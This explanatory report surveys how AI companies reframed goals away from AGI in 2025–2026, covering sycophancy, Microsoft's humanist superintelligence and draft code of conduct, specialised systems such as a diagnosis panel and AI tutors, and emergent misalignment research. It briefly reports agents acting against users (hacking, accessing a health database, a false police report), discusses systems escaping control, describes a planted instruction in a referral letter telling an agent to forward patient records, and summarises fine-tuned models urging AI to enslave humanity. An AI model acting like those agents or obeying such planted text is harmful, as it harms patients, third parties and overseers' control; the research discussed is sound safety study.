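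The record so far suggests that advertising is not necessary for sycophancy. ChatGPT carried no advertisements in April 2025, and OpenAI was still developing them at the end of that year. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and even the least sycophantic of the 11 endorsed people's actions far more often than humans did. Companies that make money in quite different ways produced sycophantic models, so a common training method seems a more likely cause than any one source of revenue.

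Advertising could still make the fault worse. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT, and their own trial found that an expressive voice increased use by about 40 per cent over text. Longer use would give a company more time to show advertisements. These results show that an engaging personality could be profitable, but not that any company chose one for that reason. A fairer comparison would give the same model to paying users and to users who see advertisements, and track how its behaviour changed over successive updates.

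A company can give users' approval less weight in training if it has something better to measure, whatever its source of income. For example, the developer of a pneumonia detector can train it on diagnoses that later tests confirmed, without considering whether doctors like the results. This favours specific goals over product goals, provided that the specific goal can be checked independently. An AI companion for lonely people also has a specific goal, but the easiest way to test whether it works is to ask users who have grown attached to it, which is not an independent check.

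### A different kind of failure

The same lawsuits now cover both flattery and loss of control over powerful systems. The eight states also complain about agents that act against their users' intentions, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of such agents. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that several advocacy groups sued five AI companies in November 2026 to stop them developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July break-in at Hugging Face. It also alleges that agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

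The victims in these incidents were not customers. A flattered user can complain, cancel a subscription or sue the company that sold it. The university could not protect itself by choosing a different chatbot, and its librarians could not give the model a thumbs-down rating. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but restoring an earlier model would not have recovered data stolen in the break-in at Hugging Face.

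A company could therefore eliminate sycophancy and still run agents it cannot control. It could also lose control of a system it never sold, so Safe Superintelligence's decision to have no early products protects potential users more clearly than it protects everyone else. OpenAI's procedures treated the two risks differently in 2025. Before release, it tested whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it had no launch test for flattery.

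The two problems share a cause. Bostrom warned in 2014 that a powerful search may satisfy the stated measure in a way nobody intended, and the GPT-4o update is a small, well-documented example. If people rate a model on how safe it seems, training might similarly reward it for hiding its faults. But the April model's flattery was plain to see, and nothing the model did stopped OpenAI from replacing it. The fault and its quick repair are therefore weak evidence about a system that could conceal what it was doing.

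## 2025 to 2026: company leaders offer other goals

In 2025, as complaints about flattering chatbots reached the courts, several AI company leaders stopped presenting AGI as the goal. Some only dropped the term, while others proposed a different product, tighter limits on what AI may do by itself, or a slower approach to more capable models. A company that only drops the term can keep training the same models, so it matters what each proposal would require the company to do.

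### A new word or a new yardstick

Sam Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". He said that people defined it differently, and that a definition based on how much of the world's work AI can do keeps shifting because work changes. He cared more that models would keep improving exponentially and that people would rely on them for more and more. This committed OpenAI only to what it was already doing. That January he had written that the company knew how to build AGI and was turning towards superintelligence. In December he suggested a test for this higher milestone: a system that could run a country, a big company or a large laboratory better than any person, even a person with AI's help. OpenAI still used the term AGI when it had something to launch. Thirteen months after the CNBC interview, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

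Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Financial Times conference in November 2025 that the arrival of human-level AI was a rather academic question, because existing AI was already general enough for a huge number of useful applications. The same week, he told the newspaper that China was going to win the AI race, then softened the claim and urged America to stay ahead. Huang thus still described AI development as a race, though he no longer treated human-level AI as its goal. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors and does well whatever goals they state.

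Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed judging AI by economic growth. In February 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 per cent. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about seven years, compared with about 35 years at the 2 per cent typical of rich countries.

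A company can't pass this test just by declaring that it has, because government statisticians calculate growth. The test also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI matters only once organisations use it. But it is a poor guide to what to build. Growth of 10 per cent could come from new medicines or from machines that replace workers, and a dangerous system would count as a success until it failed. Nadella set no date for reaching the target and no penalty for missing it, so the test commits Microsoft to little more than selling AI that businesses find worth paying for.

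### Other products

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter about "personal superintelligence". He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals, make things and be better friends. People would use it largely through devices such as glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears.

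The worry about a dole is similar to Erik Brynjolfsson's worry that people will lose their bargaining power. Zuckerberg's remedy doesn't really address it. Someone whose employer no longer needs them is in much the same position however good their glasses are, and Meta would still own the system behind the glasses.

Zuckerberg's letter proposes a different product but not a slower pace. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta had begun to glimpse its systems improving themselves. He promised to be rigorous about safety and careful about which models to release openly, but he named no limit on what the systems might do unaided. In September he said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. This still frames AI development as a race, even without the term AGI. Meta also earns almost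 all its money from advertising, and since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI to help choose the advertisements they see. A companion that followed its user through the day would be worth a lot to Meta.

Cohere, a Canadian company, and Mistral, a French one, chose to focus on business customers instead. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst told The New York Times in 2025 that the technology that companies were building was not enough to reach AGI. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, had told the same newspaper a year earlier that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as a strong atheist he did not believe in AGI.

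Both companies still train general-purpose models, because the same model may have to summarise contracts for a bank and answer questions about a manufacturer's spare parts. Both also sell agents. But a company's choice of customers can affect how much capability it pursues. Cohere designed Command A, released in March 2025, to run on two graphics processors so that firms could keep it on their own premises. Mistral released a larger model in December 2025, with 675 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Cohere's smaller model may reflect its budget as much as its goal, and its customers would presumably buy a much stronger model if it cost no more to run.

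In a New York Times essay of August 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, who studies China and technology in his office, asked the American AI industry to change its emphasis. They argued that Silicon Valley had become so fixated on AGI that it was alienating the public and passing up chances to use existing AI. In China, they wrote, companies and officials worried less about surpassing humans and more about putting current AI to work.

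Schmidt and Xu did not object to a race with China, but they feared that America would fall behind in using AI widely rather than in inventing the strongest version of it. A race to adopt AI is probably safer, because clinics in one country can use a tool without stopping clinics in another from using it, which makes the benefits easier to share, and a bad tool in a clinic does limited damage. Such a race can still reward haste, for example if a health service installs chatbots faster than it can test them. Their appeal was not binding on anyone, since neither of them ran a company that trained large models.

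### Science before chatbots

Demis Hassabis has never given up AGI as a goal, but he told The Guardian in August 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold, and perhaps cured cancer. This slower approach conflicts with OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. A few more years spent on scientific tools might have brought large benefits with less pressure to release chatbots, but governments would have had less warning of what was coming.

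Hassabis was describing a course that was not taken, so his remark does not commit Google to anything. In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged its two main AI laboratories under him, and the combined group built the general-purpose Gemini models. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. Google is rich enough to pursue a specific goal such as drug design without slowing its race to artificial general intelligence.

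### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman made the most detailed proposal. He had previously led Inflection, and by late 2025 he had run Microsoft's consumer AI for more than a year. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) announced a new research team and described what the team would and wouldn't build. Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and the choice between boom and doom, and said Microsoft would aim for specific, safe benefits for billions of people.

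Suleyman argues that an AI that could learn to learn without limit would probably go on improving until it far surpassed people at everything. Developers would then have to contain it (keep it secure and under control) and align it (make it care enough about people not to harm them). Because the system would keep changing, every company, start-up and government that had one would have to keep succeeding at both forever. Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to this problem.

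He therefore proposed a different kind of superintelligence, one that would address particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific", and have real restrictions on its autonomy. He thought a set of such systems, each far better than people in its own field, would be easier to contain and align than one system that could do everything. He wanted to avoid harm first and only then accelerate.

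Narrowness and limited autonomy are separate protections, and either can fail without the other. DeepMind's cooling system for data centres had a narrow job but still came to act without waiting for its operators. A system that knew everything but could only answer questions would have the opposite weakness, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out about tool AI in 2012. Asking for both protections is sounder than asking for one, but even together they protect less when the field itself is dangerous. An AI limited to medicine that understood disease far better than any doctor does could also help someone cause one.

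Early in the essay, Suleyman thinks this approach can deliver almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks. By the end, he hopes it "can avoid some of the risks". This weaker claim fits his admission that nobody knows how to contain such systems. His claim about benefits is also uncertain, since broad training produced abilities in translation and programming that separate projects might have missed.

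Suleyman named three areas in which humanist superintelligence would count, and they differ a good deal in how specific they are.

- Medicine is the clearest. He expected expert-level diagnosis, along with planning and prediction in hospitals, within a few years, and cited a Microsoft diagnosis system as an early sign.
- Clean energy is broader. AI would help design batteries and materials, manage electricity grids, remove carbon and make fusion work, and he predicted cheap, abundant renewable power and storage before 2040. A system that designs batteries could be as specialised as AlphaFold, but one system for the whole list would need much of physics, chemistry, engineering and economics.
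- A companion for everyone is hardly a domain at all. It would help people "learn, act, be productive and feel supported", teach pupils alongside their teachers, and take over tasks that wear its user down. That describes a general-purpose agent with a friendly manner.

Suleyman wants the companion to push back in the user's interest and to support human relationships without replacing them. But people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the problem that led OpenAI to withdraw the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. A user might like the companion whether or not it helped, and Suleyman did not explain how Microsoft would measure whether it had.

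Suleyman rejected the story of a race, but Microsoft was still competing. In the same essay, he wrote that he wanted his team to be the best place in the world to build AI, "bar none", and advertised its new cluster of chips. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reported that Microsoft was joining the race for superintelligence but would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission".

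Suleyman himself conceded the plan's main weakness, which is that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He called this a collective action problem. In the 2013 race model, a careful company protects nobody if it slows down and loses to a careless one. Suleyman's answer was coordination between companies and governments. In September 2026 he said it was time for this coordination, which meant disclosing the capabilities of each company's models to responsible third parties, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*. He would not say whether Microsoft was involved in the safety pact that Altman had hinted at days earlier. He also listed obstacles to using independent evaluators, beginning with the difficulty of finding a neutral one.

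His firmest promise, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), was that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that "has the potential to run away from us". He called this a fairly novel position in the industry, though OpenAI had made a similar promise in 2023. Neither company gave a test for when its promise would apply. Almost any capable agent has some potential to escape control, so the promise could require Microsoft to stop at once or never, depending on who decides and how.

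A post on the forum LessWrong that borrows the essay's title, *towards humanist superintelligence*, criticizes the goal for a different reason. It objects to Suleyman's wish for "subordinate, controllable" AI, which it compares to wanting machine slaves. The comparison is apt only if AI systems have interests of their own, which nobody has established. When the same attitude reappeared in Microsoft's code of conduct, Reece (2026) welcomed it as a rejection of the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer. Both the post and Reece took "humanist" to be a claim about status, but a company can hold that people matter more than AI and still build AI of any breadth or power.

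Taken at face value, the leaders' proposals would change quite different things.

| Proposal | What would change | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Huang: stop using AGI as a measure | The word | Products, autonomy and pace |
| Nadella: 10 per cent growth | The test of success | Products, autonomy and pace |
| Zuckerberg: personal superintelligence | The product, and who directs it | Autonomy and pace |
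| Cohere and Mistral: business customers | The product, and at Cohere the size of the model | Autonomy |
| Schmidt and Xu: use existing AI | Where effort goes | The race with China |
| Hassabis: science first | The order of work, and the pace of release | AGI as the goal |
| Suleyman: humanist superintelligence | The word, the breadth of each system and its autonomy; pace if a system might escape control | Competition with other laboratories |

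### What Microsoft builds

Suleyman promises the most, so Microsoft's conduct is the most useful to check. The timing of his essay, which turned away from the race to AGI, gives one reason for suspicion. It appeared nine days after Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement that allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself, which their earlier contract had prohibited. Microsoft had already released its own general-purpose text model that August, trained on about 15,000 Nvidia chips.

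When Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* appeared in September 2026, the company was promoting five of its own models on the same website. Three are specialised by the kind of output they produce (transcripts, speech or pictures), and none of the three is devoted to medicine or energy. A fourth writes software. The fifth, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model "built for the complex problems that matter most", and Microsoft AI advertised its high score on a software engineering test.

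Programming restricts a model less than almost any other speciality. Suleyman made this point himself in the interview with Herrera: an AI that can write code "can create all kinds of applications and systems", and models can now also breach systems. A coding model is therefore domain-specific only in that its skill is programming, which can be used in many other domains.

Microsoft has also gone ahead with agents. Microsoft AI describes its coding model, which works inside the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, as "agentic". In the month Suleyman's essay appeared, Microsoft began testing Windows 11 features that let agents work in the background with their own accounts. The features were off by default, and Microsoft warned that instructions hidden in a document could hijack an agent. Introducing agents with these precautions is consistent with limiting their autonomy. It is harder to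 reconcile with an AI whose most important quality is that it leaves action to people, but Suleyman never quite promised that; he ruled out "high degrees of autonomy" without defining "high".

### The draft code of conduct

Microsoft published its draft code of conduct for AI models on September 14, 2026, in the week after Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, noted that Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing". The 37-page draft is meant to guide Microsoft's models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

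*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, by the consultant Hennis (2026), gives the closest reading of the code. In the code's chain of command, its own rules come first, then the policies of the "operator" that builds a product on the model, and then the user's preferences. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and it must not hide its actions from human auditors. If it can finish a task only by seriously breaking the code, it must fail the task.

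Suppose a hospital uses an agent built on one of these models to sort referral letters until six o'clock. One letter contains an instruction to forward the patient's records to an outside address. The agent should ignore it, because text in files, web pages and messages from other AI systems has no authority by default. Before deleting duplicate records or making any other lasting change, the agent must show the hospital the change. It should not have more access to the hospital's computers than the work needs. Even if 40 letters remain at six o'clock, the agent must stop, and may not start again until someone renews its permission.

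These rules would prevent some real failures. The travel planner that rebooks a journey at two in the morning could still exist, but its owner would have to agree in advance on when it stops. Microsoft's idea of limited autonomy has also developed, since the rules set conditions for work that agents do alone, on the assumption that there will be plenty of it. The clauses Hennis describes govern how a model behaves in any field, so the preference for domain-specific systems has to rest on decisions about what to train.

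The code covers less than the headlines suggested. As Hennis points out, it applies only to Microsoft's own family of models, not to others that Microsoft uses or hosts. Microsoft has long sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service and put them in its Copilot assistants, and in 2025 it added Anthropic's models to some of those assistants. Two employees who press the same Copilot button could therefore get agents governed by different rules, so a buyer has to ask which model runs each feature to know whether the code applies.

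The code does not yet govern even Microsoft's own models. In September the company was not using it in training. It called the draft a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models behave now, and said the code does not replace safety, legal or governance procedures. The consultation was to last six weeks, with a revised version due towards the end of the year. Microsoft does not appear to have published that version by early December.

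Until it does, the more relevant document is Microsoft's February *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Under it, the company monitors its most capable models for early signs of high-risk abilities, investigates any it finds, and adds protections in proportion to the risk. OpenAI's safety rules are broadly similar. The framework is sensible, but it deals with dangerous abilities as they emerge in powerful models, whereas Suleyman's essay proposed deciding beforehand which kinds of model to build.

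### AI that improves AI

In November 2026, Suleyman returned to the central danger in his essay, AI that improves AI. He called it a dangerous capability and said it made him "really, really nervous" (Abhijith M B, 2026, *Really, really nervous*). The article complains that Microsoft was still trying to build frontier AI and adding agents to Windows 11.

Windows agents are a weak example of hypocrisy, because a company can sell an agent that tidies folders and fear AI that designs better AI without contradiction. Coding models are a better example because much of AI research is writing code, so a model that excels at software engineering already does part of the work of improving AI. Suleyman's statements on self-improvement have been consistent since he promised at Inflection to step back from it when necessary. To tell whether Microsoft has stepped back, outsiders would need to know how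 much of its research its own models do and at what point it would stop them. A commitment on both points would directly restrict the pace of capability work, which none of Microsoft's published rules clearly does.

### Whether it is marketing

A sceptic can explain all of these proposals as advertising. Each leader's preferred goal suits his business: economic growth for a company that sells software to other companies, glasses for a company that makes them, and useful applications for a company that sells the chips they run on. Suleyman and Zuckerberg both contrasted their goals with the worse intentions they attributed to unnamed rivals. The goals were easy to announce, and they appeared as the public was growing uneasy about AI. AGI may have been a slogan too. Dario Amodei told CNBC in January 2025 that he had always thought of it as a marketing term.

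But a company can mean what it advertises, and others can hold it to its claims even if its only motive is profit. Anyone with access to Microsoft's models could check whether they follow some of the rules in its draft. For example, a tester could plant an instruction in a web page to see how the model responds, or set a stopping condition to see whether the agent stops. If a model breaks the rules after Microsoft has adopted the code, customers, journalists and prosecutors can quote the company's own text, much as the eight states suing OpenAI rely on its claims about safety. Public promises may also make competitors more careful, if expectations matter as much as they do in the race models.

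This defence works much better for proposals that can be tested. A tester can quickly check whether an agent obeys a stopping condition, but nobody can show that Meta has failed to deliver personal superintelligence or that Microsoft has missed a growth target for the world. Suleyman's term "humanist" is also untestable until Microsoft says which systems it would rule out.

Microsoft's stated goals would be more credible if the company gave something up for them. Albergotti reported that it was willing to sacrifice some capability for the sake of control, and its own models do seem to have trailed the leaders. In September 2026 it was advertising MAI-Thinking-1 as "competitive" in reasoning at a "mid-weight price". But Microsoft had been free to pursue AGI alone for less than a year, and it is hard to tell from outside whether it was holding back or was simply behind. It would be clearer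 that Microsoft was holding back if it declined to finish a model that could take the lead.

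## 2025 to 2026: what specific goals have delivered, and whether such systems stay limited

When Mustafa Suleyman announced humanist superintelligence, he cited a diagnosis system that Microsoft had already built as an early sign of what such superintelligence could do. People who favor specific goals claim that aiming at a named benefit delivers more than aiming at general intelligence, and that a system with one job is easier to control. Microsoft's system and others like it help to test both claims. Either claim could be true without the other, since a system that diagnoses very well might be hard to control, and one that is easy to control might be useless.

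### One model playing five doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that instructs a single language model to play a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the three most likely illnesses and revises their probabilities after each finding. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish those illnesses. The other three argue against the leading diagnosis, oppose expensive tests that would add little, and check for errors. The panel then questions the patient, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

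One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, treated antibiotics as the likely cause. It ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, then gave the wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. When o3 simulated the panel, it raised the possibility in the first round that the patient had been exposed to a poison in the hospital. In response to a question about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking some, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed it. This investigation cost $795.

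The researchers took 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025. Each one began with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model had the full case file and released a finding only when the player asked for it. If the player ordered a test that the original doctors had not, this model made up a plausible result, so that a missing result would not be a clue. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if the patient's treatment would have been largely the same.

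| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft reported that its system was four times as accurate as doctors, but the doctors worked under unusual restrictions. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source, because the answers to these cases are on the internet. All 21 were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and attempted only the 56 most recent. Every patient in the collection also had a disease, so the test could not measure how often the system would diagnose one in a healthy person, which matters for a tool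 that might one day screen everyone who visits a clinic.

The table also shows that little of the accuracy came from specialisation. With a few lines of instructions, o3 alone beat the doctors by 59 percentage points, and the panel without a budget beat them by 62. The three-point difference was not statistically significant, though the gain from combining several panels was. The panel's clearer benefit was cutting the cost of o3's tests by 40 per cent. It helped weaker models more, and raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across all the models Nori and colleagues tried.

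MAI-DxO therefore applies general-purpose models to a specific task. Microsoft can run it on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or others, and a model that plays the roles of five doctors can still write software. The specific goal made the model use its knowledge more efficiently, but most of that knowledge came from broad training.

### Specialists against generalists

MAI-DxO doesn't show whether a model trained specially for medicine would do better still. Earlier studies suggest that it often would not. In 2023 Nori and other Microsoft researchers used carefully designed prompts to test GPT-4 on a standard set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It answered 90.2 per cent correctly, against 86.5 per cent for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained further on medical material. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and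 colleagues, 2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. In one set of tests on medical questions, the medical version did clearly better in 12 per cent of comparisons and clearly worse in 38 per cent. The general models had probably already been trained on much of the same medical text, so the extra training added little. These were exam questions, however, and a hospital might still prefer a medical model for other reasons, such as running it on its own computers.

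In mathematics, too, a general-purpose system has outscored specialised ones. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025, a version of the general-purpose Gemini scored 35, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. The results don't isolate the effect of specialisation, because they are separated by a year of progress, but Google evidently did not need a specialised system to improve on its 2024 score.

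AlphaFold is the best example in favour of specialised training. It learned from measured protein structures, and training on text could not have replaced that data. Specialised training seems to help most when the knowledge a system needs is not in text.

The general models' largest success came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University presented a stronger solution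 to the Navier–Stokes problem than one OpenAI had released in September.

Claude is a general-purpose model, but Alpöge gave it a very specific goal and steered the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then moved it to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The result supports the case for specific goals at least as much as the case for general intelligence. It also depended on Lean, a very narrow tool, to check the proof, because nobody could have read 17 million lines. In 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to tool AI on the grounds that people cannot check a plan too large to read. Lean solves that problem for mathematics, but no similar checker exists for a medical treatment or an economic policy.

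A biological result from the same company was harder to assess. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted to edit genes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported the doubts of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had worked on such systems at the University of Copenhagen. He said the team there had shared its unpublished research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought people had probably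 guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

The dispute is about how independently Claude worked, not about whether the enzymes exist. If the agents had no help, they took less than a day to find something specialists considered worth pursuing. But in early October nobody knew what the enzymes did, so the discovery had not benefited anyone outside the laboratory. AlphaFold's predictions, by contrast, were useful to biologists as soon as DeepMind released them.

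### Four trials of AI tutors

Critics of the race often recommend teaching as a goal for AI, and in 2026 researchers reported several large randomised trials of AI tutors. They measured the effects in standard deviations, and a gain of 0.26 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Tutor | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| 12 schools in Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Gemini, in lessons that teachers planned | +0.26 |
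| 18 schools in Tennessee, two years | Khanmigo, on the Khan Academy website | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| A large American university, one term | An assistant based on GPT-4o, using course materials | −0.37 in sections of the same course |
| 19 universities, three terms | Tools that each instructor designed | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers introduced a mathematics topic, had pupils work on it in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Gemini mostly asked questions and gave a direct solution in only 2 per cent of its messages. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the exams. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from that of the tablets, the pair work or the novelty. The size of the effect is also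 uncertain, and could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.49.

Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above average, and only 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that better models alone will not fix this, and they say the teachers' contribution is as essential as Gemini's.

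Pupils in Tennessee who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy in daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, would not give them answers, but they could ask it for hints with one click. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that 96 per cent of pupils tried it. But the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one or two words or a click on a suggested prompt. The pupils' gains were about what earlier research would predict for the same website without a tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Sal Khan, emphasised a different estimate from the study, a gain of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. That figure covers the exercises and the tutor together, so it is better evidence for regular practice than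 for AI. The whole programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, so even a small gain is fairly good value.

The provost of the University of Maryland wanted a trial before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. Researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports that final grades fell, with estimated losses more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. About 74 per cent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent for comments on their own work.

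Some of that lost participation may be harmless, for example if students asked the assistant when an essay was due instead of opening the course page. But the measure also included quizzes and submitted assignments. If these counted towards the grade, students could have lost marks without learning any less. The estimated fall of 0.29 across all the courses was less certain than the estimate for sections of the same course.

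A larger trial reached the opposite result a few weeks later. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors in technical subjects to design their own AI tools. The tools included simulated clients to interview, coaches that replied with questions, and practice exams. Scores rose on exams that students took without AI. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to fit the tools to their classes. This is plausible, but the Maryland professors also chose which materials their assistant used and whether it answered directly or coached, so the contrast between the trials is smaller than it first appears. The larger trial was still too small to show which designs worked.

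All these projects had the specific goal of helping students learn, but their results ranged from clear harm to a substantial gain. The type of underlying model doesn't explain the difference, since the tutors in Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland were all built on general-purpose models. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors made from general models and two prompts matched human tutors in preparing students for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. What the tutor is allowed to do probably matters more. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in exams taken without it. A version restricted to giving guidance avoided this harm. Restricting a general model for one purpose can therefore make it more useful as well as safer.

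### A society of small experts

Five researchers at Princeton University want to replace the general engine as well. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small models, each better than people in one domain. A general front-end model would divide each question and pass the parts to the relevant specialist models. To assess a new medicine, for example, it might query a biochemistry model and a law model, then combine their answers.

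The experts would learn from explicit maps of their field instead of from internet text. A map of pharmacology might record that one drug blocks a certain enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down a second drug. A program can combine these two facts to produce both a question about what happens if a patient takes both drugs and the answer, which is that the second drug builds up in the body. Developers could use many such questions to teach a small model to reason in steps without relying on another AI's guesses. Belova and colleagues think language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming because those fields already have precise rules of this kind. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits that view, but o3's success on difficult medical cases is harder to reconcile with it.

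Belova and colleagues object to general models largely because of how much energy these models use. Developers train a model once, but it uses energy every time somebody asks it a question, and models that reason at length use far more per question. In a society of experts, only the experts relevant to a question would run, and some could run on a phone. Belova and colleagues expect this to cut energy use per question by orders of magnitude.

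How much computing power the society saves depends on the model it replaces. The computing power a model needs for each word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses. Suppose a question goes to a front-end model with 3 billion parameters and two experts with 8 billion each, and all three write about the same amount. Together they use 19 billion. Mistral's large model has 675 billion parameters, but it is divided into parts and uses only about 41 billion for any one word. The society would therefore save about half the computing power, and less if the experts had to exchange many messages. Compared with a model that used all 675 billion parameters for every word, it would need about one thirty-fifth of the computing power. The society would also fit on smaller machines, because Mistral's model has to hold all of its parameters in memory.

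The proposal updates Eric Drexler's idea of separate AI services. In both, an expert may miss whatever falls between two fields. The proposal also offers less safety than the word "specific" suggests. Belova and colleagues say a society could approach the breadth of AGI by adding experts. The front-end model would then direct a system with very general abilities, even if each expert was narrow. If the experts ran on people's own phones, a developer that discovered a dangerous fault could not simply switch them off.

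### When narrow training changes everything else

Developers usually make a specialised language model by training a general one further on examples from one field. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that such training can make a model behave harmfully outside that field, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI, but afterwards the model sometimes told users that AI should enslave humanity, or gave them dangerous advice on matters unrelated to programming. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, compared with almost none of the original model's.

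*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains that in control experiments, the effect did not appear when the example code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something broader from the deception, perhaps that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users.

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect with training material closer to the goals the critics favour. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A company that trained a general model on carelessly collected medical conversations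 could therefore change the model's behaviour outside medicine. OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect too, but found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

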